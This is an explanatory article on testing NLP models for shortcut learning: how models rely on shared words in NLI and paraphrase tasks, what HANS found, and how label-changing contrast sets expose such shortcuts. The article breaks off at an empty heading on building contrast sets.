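# Testing for shortcut learning with small edits that change the correct label but not the shared words

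## Text matching, shortcuts and the edited-pair test

In text matching tasks, a program takes two texts and determines how they relate, such as whether one follows from the other or whether both describe the same thing. The programs are mostly language models, which learn the task from examples that people have already answered. Texts that agree in meaning tend to share words, so a model can get many of the examples right by doing little more than counting the shared words, and an ordinary test score does not show whether it does this. The edited-pair test checks for this shortcut. A tester makes a small change to one of the texts that changes the correct answer but not the shared words, then sees whether the model's answer changes too.

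### The tasks and their correct answers

In natural language inference (NLI), a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which introduced the HANS test set, gives an example with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails it, but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not.

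Most NLI datasets split the second kind of case into contradiction (the hypothesis is false) and neutral (the premise leaves it open). McCoy and colleagues merged the two into a single label, non-entailment, because either could apply to sentences like these. If the judge paid the actor, the actor may also have paid the judge, so the hypothesis is strictly neutral, though most readers would take the premise to rule it out.

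NLI was for years a standard test of language understanding. By 2024 almost all developers of large language models had stopped reporting it; Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found GPT-3 to be the only exception among the major releases. NLI has since been used as a component of other systems. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, use a fairly small NLI model to catch unsupported statements in AI-written text. A language model first splits the text into single claims. The NLI model then compares each claim with up to 31 passages of the source document, ranging in length from the whole document to a sixteenth of it. The system flags the text if the evidence against any claim is stronger than the evidence for it. If a summary changed "the judge paid the actor" to "the actor paid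 the judge", an NLI model that relied on shared words would miss the error.

That system checks a claim against evidence it is given. In the version of the task that *FEVER* (2018) made popular, the program must also find the evidence, in the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages, before it labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Comparing the claim with the evidence is then much the same as in NLI.

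Paraphrase identification is a more symmetrical task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. According to *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), two of the best-known datasets are one of sentence pairs from news articles and one of question pairs from the website Quora. Record matching (also called "entity matching") is the task of deciding whether two database entries describe the same product, book or person. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows two film records that share the title *From Time to Time* and the director Julian Fellowes but are dated 2012 and 2009. The dataset labels them as different films.

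The gold label is the answer that a dataset's makers accept as correct, and it normally comes from people. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how this worked for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers wrote hypotheses to go with photo captions, and four more people then labeled about a tenth of the pairs. For these pairs, a label became gold if at least three of the five people, including the original writer, chose it. About 2% of the checked pairs had no such majority, and all five people agreed on only 58%.

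Only some of that disagreement is carelessness. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences describe the same event. If they may describe different events, the pair is neutral. Bowman and colleagues point out that either convention leads to odd results elsewhere. When Madaan and colleagues examined 40 NLI pairs that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly got wrong, they found room for interpretation in every one. The label on the film records is doubtful too. Zhang and colleagues attribute the "different" label to differing years and durations, but the durations, 95 minutes and 1 hour 35 minutes, are equal. Only the year differs, as it would if a single film were listed under two release dates. Such doubts affect an edited-pair test more than an ordinary test because it depends on the edit having really changed the correct answer.

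### What a shortcut is

Researchers usually test a model on data held back from training. Bowman and colleagues set aside 10,000 SNLI pairs for testing and 10,000 for development, and left the rest for training. A model that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on new pairs. But training and test pairs come from the same source, so they share any accidental regularities, and a model that has learned these will do well on both.

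Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped cases of this sort under the name "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They describe the possible decision rules as nested groups. Some rules fit the training data, and some of those also fit test data from the same source, so they score well on benchmarks. This last group includes the intended rule, which still works when the data changes in some systematic way, and shortcuts, which fail. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners, and the network learns to use the corner to tell them apart. It scores very well on further pictures of the same kind but does no better than guessing once the shapes move.

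A shortcut is a rule that predicts the label on the usual data but is not the intended rule, so it fails on examples where the two give different labels. Geirhos and colleagues list "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect" among the earlier names for shortcut learning. Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them.

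The film records come from a dataset where this happened by accident. Pairs with identical titles made up 0.5% of the non-matching pairs in the training data and 28.7% in the test data, so the rule that records with the same title describe the same film was nearly perfect in training but poor in testing. Zhang and colleagues trained models of several sizes on this dataset. Among the models that read both records together and output a class, precision (the share of declared matches that are real) averaged 96.9% for the smallest and 76.4% for the largest, although the largest model's precision varied widely between training runs. When they redistributed the data so that same-title non-matches were about equally common in every part, precision was around 97% at every size.

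It is easy to slide from "the data contains this pattern" to "the model uses it". Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, keep the two apart. On their definition, an attribute $a$ of the input has a spurious correlation with a label $y$ in the training data when

$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y),$$

that is, when the attribute shifts the odds of the label. (Taken alone the condition is too loose, since attributes that truly bear on the answer meet it as well. Someone still has to judge which ones the task allows.) In MultiNLI, a later alternative to SNLI that covers more genres of text, the word "never" goes with the label contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86. That is a fact about MultiNLI. To learn whether a given model depends on the word, one has to change the input and see what the model does.

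### Three ways to measure overlap

For text matching, the relevant attribute is pair overlap, the share of tokens that the two compared texts have in common. A token is the unit of text a model processes, either a word or a piece of a word. Below, each whole word counts as one token, and capitalization doesn't matter.

Jaccard similarity takes the set of distinct tokens in each text, $A$ and $B$, and divides the number they share by the number in either:

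$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

"The actor paid the judge" has four distinct words. "The judge was paid by the actor" has the same four plus "was" and "by". Their Jaccard similarity is therefore 4/6, or 0.67.

For NLI, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, use a one-sided measure, the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. "Coverage" is a convenient name for it:

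$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|h \cap p|}{|h|}.$$

Here coverage is 4/4, or 1.0. Extra words in the premise don't lower it, which suits a task where the premise is usually the longer text (in SNLI, 14.1 tokens on average against 8.3 for the hypothesis). But coverage does not reliably indicate entailment. In examples from Rajaee and colleagues, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside" with a coverage of zero, while "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" does not entail "The young man is giving the old man a hug", even though coverage is complete.

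The third measure pays attention to repeated words. Write each text as a list of word counts, $x$ and $y$, and take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}.$$

"The" occurs twice in both the hypothesis and the premise, and no other word repeats in either one. The dot product is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 and the vector lengths are √7 and √9, so the cosine is 7 / (√7 × √9) ≈ 0.88.

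The other premise, "The actor was paid by the judge", has the same seven words in a different order, so all three numbers are unchanged. Any rule that uses only overlap, whatever its formula or cut-off, must give both premises the same answer. Only one premise entails the hypothesis, so the rule gets exactly one wrong. Overlap rules have the same problem in paraphrase identification. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contrasts flights from New York to Florida with flights from Florida to New York. The cosine between the two phrases is 1, the same as for two identical phrases.

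Easier checks can miss a program that only measures word overlap. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) examines programs that score whether a simplified legal text keeps the meaning of the original. Developers commonly check that such a program gives its highest score to a sentence paired with itself and its lowest to a sentence paired with an unrelated one. Word overlap and similarity of meaning are both high in the first pair and both low in the second, so any score that simply rises with overlap passes both checks. Exposing the shortcut requires a pair with high overlap but different meanings, such as a Quebec statute and a copy in which *doit* (must) has become *peut* (may).

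Bowman and colleagues (2015) gave their classifier the number and percentage of shared words as explicit inputs, so it was clear that the classifier used overlap. A present-day model receives only the text, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour whether it uses overlap. The question is still open for recent models. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested models built to place texts of similar meaning close together. The models did almost perfectly when a distractor that shared words with the original differed from it in a named entity, but much worse when only an attribute or a relation, such as who paid whom, had changed.

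### Pair overlap is not edit size

An original input together with its label-changing edit makes an edited pair. (A contrast set is a group of such edits around one original.) In a matching task each member of the edited pair already contains two texts, so there are two different comparisons to make, and it is easy to confuse them. Pair overlap compares the two texts inside one input. Edit size compares the edited input with the original one, for instance by the share of tokens that changed. The actor and the judge can be edited in ways that move one of these and not the other:

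| Input | Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | Coverage | Jaccard | Cosine | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The judge was paid by the actor | The actor paid the judge | entailment | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.88 | – |
| Roles swapped | The actor was paid by the judge | The actor paid the judge | non-entailment | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 2 of 12 |
| One noun replaced | The judge was paid by the actor | The actor paid the lawyer | non-entailment | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 1 of 12 |
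| Nouns and verb replaced | The senator was thanked by the lawyer | The lawyer thanked the senator | entailment | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 6 of 12 |

Replacing one noun is the smallest edit in the table, but it is useless for detecting the overlap shortcut. "Lawyer" does not occur in the premise, so a rule that answers "entailment" whenever coverage is complete will correctly change its answer without using any information about who paid whom. In the last row, half the tokens are new but the overlap is unchanged. The test must hold pair overlap fixed, while the edit only has to be small enough that little else changes along with the label.

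Part of the confusion arises because the same formulas can measure either edit size or pair overlap. Baral reports a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.93 between original and edited sentences. This figure measures both, because the programs under test compare those same two sentences. A sentence paired with its own copy would score 1.0. In the actor example, the two values differ widely. The Jaccard similarity between the two premises is 1.0, because a swap doesn't change the set of words, while the pair overlap is 0.67.

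*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) measures the overlap between premise and hypothesis by Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Its common name, edit distance, can also mislead, because nobody has edited either text. The distance depends on word order. Counted in whole words, "The actor paid the judge" is four steps from the premise that entails it and only two from the premise that does not. A rule that called everything within three steps an entailment would change its answer when the roles swap, but would be wrong both times. Keeping the words fixed therefore defeats rules that ignore word order, but some crude rules that use word order can still change their answers, so it matters whether both answers are right as well as whether they differ.

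If the model's answer changes from "entailment" to "non-entailment" when the actor and the judge trade places, that suggests the model uses something beyond the shared words. An unchanged answer suggests that it relies on those words, or on something else that the edit didn't change.

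## Token overlap as a shortcut

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training examples. If a crude rule already gets nearly all of those examples right, few errors remain from which the model can learn a better rule. In text matching, the crude rule is that texts with the same words have the same meaning, and the standard datasets contain very few pairs that contradict it.

### How rarely the data contradict the rule

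McCoy and colleagues counted the pairs in MultiNLI's training set in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. There are 2,419 such pairs among 392,702, and 2,158 of them are entailments. A model that always answers "entailment" for these pairs is right about 89% of the time, and the 261 exceptions may be too few for it to learn otherwise. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn to answer "contradiction" in such cases and still use the overlap rule for the rest. That leaves 128 exceptions, or about one training pair in 3,000. One of them pairs the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

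Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, repeated the count on almost the same data, split it by all three labels, and found 2,139 entailments, 172 contradictions and 69 neutral pairs. The three labels are about equally common in MultiNLI, so an entailment pair is roughly 31 times as likely as a neutral pair to have complete coverage. Zhang and Pavlick also further trained (fine-tuned) Meta's Llama 2 7B on MultiNLI and had it write 1.8 million new pairs. Complete coverage occurred in 3.9% of the model's entailment pairs, against 1.6% of the human-written ones. Of all the model-written pairs with complete coverage, 92% were entailments, up from 90% in the original data, so training data written by a model can carry the same pattern.

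The pattern probably starts with how people write the examples. An easy way to write a sentence that must be true given a premise is to leave out part of the premise. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that any NLI dataset written by crowd workers in this way would have few counterexamples to the pattern. Newer datasets still have this problem. *SEA-NLI* (2026) presents an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, filtered to reduce such cues. After filtering, the average Jaccard similarity was still 0.41 for entailments, 0.34 for contradictions and 0.30 for neutral pairs. Guessing the label from overlap alone was right 54% of the time, and 40% on a harder subset, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three labels.

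Paraphrase data have the same gap. Quora Question Pairs contains about 400,000 pairs, and in roughly 1,000 of them both questions use exactly the same words. According to Zhang and colleagues, who built the PAWS dataset, only about 20% of those 1,000 pairs differ in meaning. So the dataset has only around 200 examples in which rearranging the words changes the meaning. After fine-tuning on Quora's pairs, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored over 90% on Quora's own pairs but 33% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would have done nearly as well.

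### What HANS tests and what it found

HANS covers three versions of the overlap rule. In this table, each version after the first is a special case of the one above it, and each row's counts include those of the rows below it.

| Rule | The premise supposedly entails | Pair on which the rule fails | MultiNLI pairs for | MultiNLI pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor / The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
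| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced / The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran / The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

For each of the three rules, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. They kept the three groups separate, so no hypothesis in the lexical overlap group is an unbroken run of words from its premise. A model that relies entirely on the lexical overlap rule will answer "entailment" every time and be right on half of HANS.

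Two controls in HANS rule out simpler explanations for a model's answers. The first controls for plausibility. A model could reject the hypothesis "The book read the student" without using the premise "The student read the book", because books don't read. HANS therefore uses nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences in either order. The second controls for unfamiliar grammar. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly learn this if its training data only included "believed" with a person as its object. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each construction they needed.

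Some HANS templates closely match each other, although the examples are not written as edited pairs. For passive sentences, one template produces hypotheses that preserve the roles of, for example, the actor and the judge, and another produces hypotheses that reverse them.

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI. One ignores word order, one reads the words in sequence, one uses a grammatical tree of each sentence, and the fourth is BERT. On ordinary MultiNLI pairs they scored between 67% and 84%, with BERT the best. On HANS they got nearly all the entailments right, and in most cases fewer than 10% of the non-entailments. Averaged over the templates, BERT got 16% of the non-entailments right for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. Its results for lexical overlap differ a lot by construction:

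| Construction | BERT, entailment pairs | BERT, non-entailment pairs | Example of non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 77% | 39% | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists / The presidents saw the tourists |
| Prepositional phrase | 100% | 25% | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors / The doctors saw the manager |
| Relative clause | 99% | 18% | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw / The banker called the tourists |
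| Passive | 100% | 0% | The senators were helped by the managers / The senators helped the managers |
| Subject and object swapped | – | 0% | The senators mentioned the artist / The artist mentioned the senators |

The 39% on conjunctions is less impressive because BERT also answered "non-entailment" for 23% of the conjunctions that are entailments, so part of its success comes from rejecting conjunctions more often in general. On passives it answered "entailment" practically every time, regardless of who helped whom, so an edit that swapped the two roles would have left its answer unchanged. BERT did better with some constituents. It accepted "The banker ran" when the premise began "Because the banker ran", and about half the time it correctly rejected "The senators ran" when the premise began "Unless the senators ran".

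People can do the task. Three linguists who did not know HANS averaged 97% accuracy. McCoy and colleagues excluded more than half of the crowd workers for failing simple control questions, and the rest averaged 76%. These workers found the sentences hard, but they were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%). If they had been relying on shared words, they would have made most of their errors on non-entailments, as the models did.

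Scores vary between studies. Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT three times and averaged 29% on the HANS non-entailments. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, got 48%. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, trained BERT ten times and found that it answered "entailment" on 95% of HANS examples, half of which are non-entailments. So the size of the bias is uncertain for any one training run, but its direction is the same in each study.

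HANS can only test rules that somebody already suspects. Ravuru and Srivastava automated the search for such rules. They used a language model to propose surface patterns and kept those that correlated with a particular label in MultiNLI. They then edited each pattern out of some examples while keeping the correct answer the same, and checked whether the tested model's probability for that label fell. The search found word overlap and negation without anyone naming them in advance. The edits confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

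### Just below full overlap

All HANS hypotheses have complete coverage. To see what happens elsewhere, Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI, tested them on the whole of SNLI, and grouped the results by coverage. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Coverage | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
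| 1.0 | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 0.8 to below 1.0 | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| above 0 to below 0.2 | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| 0 | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

BERT's accuracy on non-entailment jumps from 13.3% to 83.0% as soon as coverage is less than complete. As coverage falls further, the errors shift to entailment, and BERT recognises barely more than half of the entailments when premise and hypothesis share only a few words. The model treats a lack of shared words as a sign of non-entailment, which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse bias. This bias affects a much wider range of pairs than the familiar one, and methods that reduce the familiar bias do little to reduce it.

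The jump does not necessarily mean that BERT starts using a better rule just below complete coverage, because a hypothesis with incomplete coverage contains at least one word that the premise lacks, and that word often decides the answer. In one of Rajaee and colleagues' examples, the premise has two men in wheelchairs reaching for a basketball and the hypothesis has two women. A model can get this right by comparing "men" with "women", without working out who is doing what to whom. The 13.3% is also somewhat uncertain, because Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI's labels are noisy, especially in its rarer groups, and non-entailments with complete coverage are such a group. But BERT shows the same bias on HANS, where the labels follow from the grammar of the templates.

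In an edited-pair test, a small change in overlap can therefore change which bias is being tested. For example, changing "The actor paid the judge" to "The actor paid the lawyer" lowered coverage from 1.0 to 0.75. BERT misses most non-entailments at 1.0 but gets 86% of them right at 0.75, so its answer will probably change, and a tester might wrongly conclude that it doesn't use the overlap shortcut. The opposite mistake is also possible, because if an edit makes the hypothesis true but leaves it with few words from the premise, a wrong answer may come from the reverse bias. Testers need to check each pair's coverage before and after the edit, since an average over the test set can hide the pairs that moved out of the top band.

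### Where the bias comes from

The bias could come from the training data or from the design of the model. A model that ignores word order cannot learn who paid whom from any training data, so its design alone is enough to produce the bias. Design also made some difference among the other models. After training on the same pairs, the model that uses grammatical trees got about 10% of the constituent non-entailments right, while the one that reads words in sequence got 1%.

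Most of the evidence suggests that the training data is to blame. Earlier work had shown that BERT can match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% when HANS swapped the two. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT had the information it needed, but that training on MultiNLI didn't sufficiently teach it to use that information for inference. Consistent with this, most of their models did well on HANS after they added similar examples to the training data.

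Zhang and Pavlick produced the bias deliberately by selecting model-written training pairs so that every entailment had complete coverage and no other pair did. As they trained Llama 2 on these pairs, its accuracy on HANS non-entailments with lexical overlap fell towards zero. Ordinary model-written data, in which the pattern is only slightly stronger than in MultiNLI, had no such consistent effect. The model's design was the same throughout, so the difference came from the data.

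BERT and its successors learn in two stages. Pre-training on a large body of general text comes first, and fine-tuning on the task follows. Rajaee and colleagues tested BERT before fine-tuning by putting a blank between premise and hypothesis and checking whether the model preferred "yes", "maybe" or "no". It got 57.5% of HANS entailments right and 53.1% of non-entailments, so it hardly favoured either label. The balance changed quickly with fine-tuning:

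| Training examples (K) | HANS entailment | HANS non-entailment | Ordinary MultiNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 53.1% | 42.0% |
| 16 | 73.2% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 32 | 98.3% | 3.3% | 46.9% |
| 512 | 100% | 0.1% | 61.4% |

Balancing the training examples by overlap helped a little. With 512 balanced examples, BERT got 15.8% of the non-entailments right, though results varied widely between runs. Rajaee and colleagues concluded that the bias comes from fine-tuning, not pre-training.

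That conclusion seems slightly too strong. Before fine-tuning, BERT scored 42% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, where guessing gets about 33%, and a model that can barely do the task has little chance to show a shortcut. The speed of the change is also hard to explain by fine-tuning alone. Complete coverage occurs in about 0.6% of MultiNLI pairs, so a random sample of 32 pairs usually contains none, and even a sample of 32 pairs per label contains none more often than not. BERT must usually have learned the looser tendency for entailments to share more words, then extended it to pairs with complete coverage. It could hardly do this from so few examples unless pre-training had already made overlap an easy feature to use. On this reading, fine-tuning teaches BERT to associate that feature with the label "entailment". Rizwan and colleagues found that shared words influence the internal representations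 of large language models at every depth, which fits this account.

### Larger and newer models

Fine-tuning still produces the overlap bias in models far larger than BERT. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MultiNLI. Both models scored 92% or more on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. On HANS, Llama got 99.9% of entailments right but only 39.2% of non-entailments, and Qwen got 99.2% and 45.1%. Both did much better than BERT did in 2019, but their accuracy on non-entailments was still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

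Most people now use large language models without fine-tuning them. Min and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on HANS this way, asking for yes-or-no answers. It scored 82%, compared with 91% on MultiNLI, and adding five worked examples to the prompt did not raise the HANS score. The scores are not split by label, so they don't show directly whether GPT-4o leans towards "entailment", but another result suggests that it does. When Min and colleagues added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o answered "no" 1,759 more times and its HANS score rose to 87%, so at least some of its original errors must have been false entailments.

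GPT-4o dates from 2024, and there appear to be no published HANS or PAWS scores for the leading models of late 2026. A high score would be hard to interpret because both datasets have been public since 2019 and may be in the models' training data. Other evidence about overlap is indirect. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* reports that Qwen2.5 72B did best on the metaphor datasets with the most overlap between premise and hypothesis, but those datasets also differ in other ways.

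Recent work offers more on the broader question of whether large models depend on particular words. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced meaningful words in questions about cause and effect with placeholders such as X1 and X2. Unlike the edits in an edited-pair test, these replacements are meant to preserve the correct answer, so a model that works from the structure of the question should do equally well on both versions. Caliper does not measure pair overlap.

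Its main source of questions is CLadder, a set of yes/no problems that state some probabilities and ask what follows from them. One problem gives the chance of an alarm ringing as 42% for people who don't drink coffee and 66% for those who do, then asks whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. The answer depends only on the numbers. Yu and Zhou also used two multiple-choice tests of everyday causal reasoning, CRASS and e-CARE. They tested nine large models of the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Hermes families, and separately DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers:

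| Test | Guessing | Nine models, original | Nine models, placeholders | Mean drop in points | Range of drops | Drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, questions about interventions | 50% | 64% | 57% | 7 | −1 to 10 | 3 |
| CRASS | 25% | 92% | 62% | 30 | 22 to 38 | 16 |
| e-CARE | 50% | 81% | 63% | 18 | 13 to 21 | 15 |

The large drops on CRASS and e-CARE are difficult to interpret. CLadder lists the variables in each question, so Yu and Zhou could replace only those. For CRASS and e-CARE, which have no such list, they replaced every noun. An everyday question may be unanswerable without its nouns. On e-CARE, models lost more correct answers on items with more replaced nouns, which is expected whether they use words as a shortcut or the edit removes information they need.

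The CLadder result is smaller but cleaner, though some of its edits also went wrong. In the coffee problem, the program replaced "drinking" but not "drink" elsewhere, so the question became "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?" Yu and Zhou argue that these errors cannot explain the drop, since five smaller models showed no drop on CLadder's simpler questions about observed probabilities. But those models scored only 51% on the original versions, so their scores had almost no room to fall.

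The CLadder questions that use invented words as names provide a better argument. These questions are grammatical and still contain the numbers needed to answer them. Two of the five smaller models gave the same answer to nearly all of them, and the other three scored close to chance even before the edit. With familiar words, the five had averaged 62% on questions about interventions, so much of that accuracy seems to depend on the words. The drops were also largest for topics where common knowledge suggests an answer, such as vaccines (21 points) and smoking (12 points).

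The implications for the best current models are less clear, because Yu and Zhou tested none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They also scored the nine large models on immediate answers, without letting them work through the probabilities first. DeepSeek-R1 could work through them, and its scores dropped less on all three tests, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. Even when answering immediately, a model can be right without familiar words. After seeing five example questions with answers, Qwen2.5 14B got 72% of the placeholder questions right, compared with 64% on the original wording without examples.

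## Contrast sets: small edits that change the correct label

An ordinary test set can hardly show whether a model relies on the overlap rule. About one pair in 3,000 in MultiNLI's training data contradicts the rule without also containing a negation that would help a model. A test set of 10,000 pairs from the same source would have about three such pairs, and a model that got all three wrong would lose only 0.03 percentage points of accuracy. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) call such underrepresented regions systematic gaps. They propose editing existing test examples so that the edited versions fall in the gaps.

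### Gaps and local edits

Gardner and colleagues explain the problem with points on a plane, each carrying one of two labels. The true boundary between the labels is winding, but if the people who collect the data never sample certain regions, a much simpler line may separate the points they do collect. The training and test data both lack points from these regions, so a model that has learned the simpler line scores well on the test. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. In SNLI, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment pairs, in either the training or the test data, so a model can score better by treating them as signs of non-entailment.

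Nobody can fill every gap in a language dataset, so Gardner and colleagues look only at the surroundings of individual test examples. They call the chosen example $x$ the pivot. Given a distance $d$ between inputs and a small limit $\epsilon$, the local decision boundary around the pivot is the set of nearby inputs together with their correct labels:

$$\{(x',y') \mid d(x,x') < \epsilon\}.$$

A decision boundary is normally the surface between two labels, but texts are discrete, so a set of labelled points is easier to define. A contrast set $C(x)$ is any sample from this set, usually chosen so that $y' \neq y$. A model's consistency is the share of contrast sets in which it labels every member correctly, including the pivot.

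In practice, experts judge what counts as a similar but meaningfully different input rather than computing $d$, so edit size has no fixed limit. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, measured 76 of Gardner and colleagues' edited film reviews. On average, the insertions, deletions and substitutions amounted to 15% of a review's words, far more than the two swapped nouns in the actor and judge example.

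### Older versions of the idea

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, such as "let" and "lit", to show that a difference in one sound can change a word's meaning. In artificial intelligence, the best-known forerunner of contrast sets is the Winograd schema. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern) defines it as a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words and contain a pronoun whose referent changes with those words. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

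The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that this blocks many shortcuts, because any clue outside the changed word points to the same referent in both sentences and so must be wrong in one of them. A program that always picks the most recently mentioned noun will be right half the time on average. The overlap rule fails on the actor and the judge for the same reason.

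But the changed word can still provide a clue to the answer. Levesque and colleagues reject a schema in which a racecar zooms by a school bus because it was going so "fast" or "slow", since a program could get the answer from how often "racecar" and "fast" occur together alone. Avoiding such clues while keeping the sentences natural was hard, and Davis wrote about three schemas an hour. In a 2016 competition, no program did much better than chance. By 2019, language models were over 90% accurate, but Kocijan and colleagues do not accept this as proof of common sense.

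Gardner and colleagues adopted the paired design but applied it to test examples from existing datasets, so the edited examples stay close to the data models train on. They also allowed more than one edit per example.

### Four things that are easy to confuse with contrast sets

Suppose a model answers "entailment" exactly when every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Its input is the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", and it correctly answers "entailment". Testers with different aims might edit the premise in these ways:

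| Purpose of the edit | Edited premise | Gold label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast set | The actor was paid by the judge | non-entailment | entailment |
| Paraphrase test | The judge has been paid by the actor | entailment | entailment |
| Adversarial example | The judge was overpaid by the actor | entailment | non-entailment |
| Explaining the model's decision | The judge was thanked by the actor | non-entailment | non-entailment |

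A paraphrase test uses label-preserving edits and checks that the model's answer stays the same. The model in the table passes, as would a model that always answered "entailment". Some researchers also use the name "contrast set" for label-preserving edits. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) uses it for rewrites by language models that are meant to keep the original label. A score on these rewrites can't be read as a score on label-changing edits, because an unchanged answer is right only when the label stays the same.

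Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024) avoid the problem in *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies* by giving the two kinds of edit separate symbols. One of their label-changing edits changed the instruction from pushing a block right to pushing it left, but the simulated robot still pushed it right.

An adversarial example also keeps the correct label, but the tester searches for an edit that changes a particular model's answer from right to wrong. Gardner and colleagues call this almost the opposite of their method. The editor of a contrast set changes the correct label and doesn't check how any model responds.

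Explanatory edits are chosen to change the model's prediction, whether or not the correct label changes. MiCE, a program built by Ross and colleagues, blanks out the words that most influence the prediction and has a language model fill the blanks. It repeats this until it finds a small edit that changes the prediction. In one film review full of praise, MiCE changed the final "7/10" to "4/10", and the model's prediction went from positive to negative, though a person would presumably still call the review positive. The edit is useful because it shows that the model uses the numerical rating as a shortcut, which an expert rewriting the praise might never touch. On the 76 reviews that both people and MiCE edited, MiCE changed only about 30% of the original words that people had changed. Ross and colleagues also report a "flip rate", but theirs is the share of inputs for which MiCE finds a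 successful edit, so it measures the editing program and not the model under test.

Hard cases can also occur naturally, such as the MultiNLI pair about accuracy being a subcategory of consistency. A model that gets this pair right may just tend to answer "non-entailment", and a tester can't rule that out without a closely matched entailment pair. A naturally hard example may also be hard for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

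### Building a contrast set

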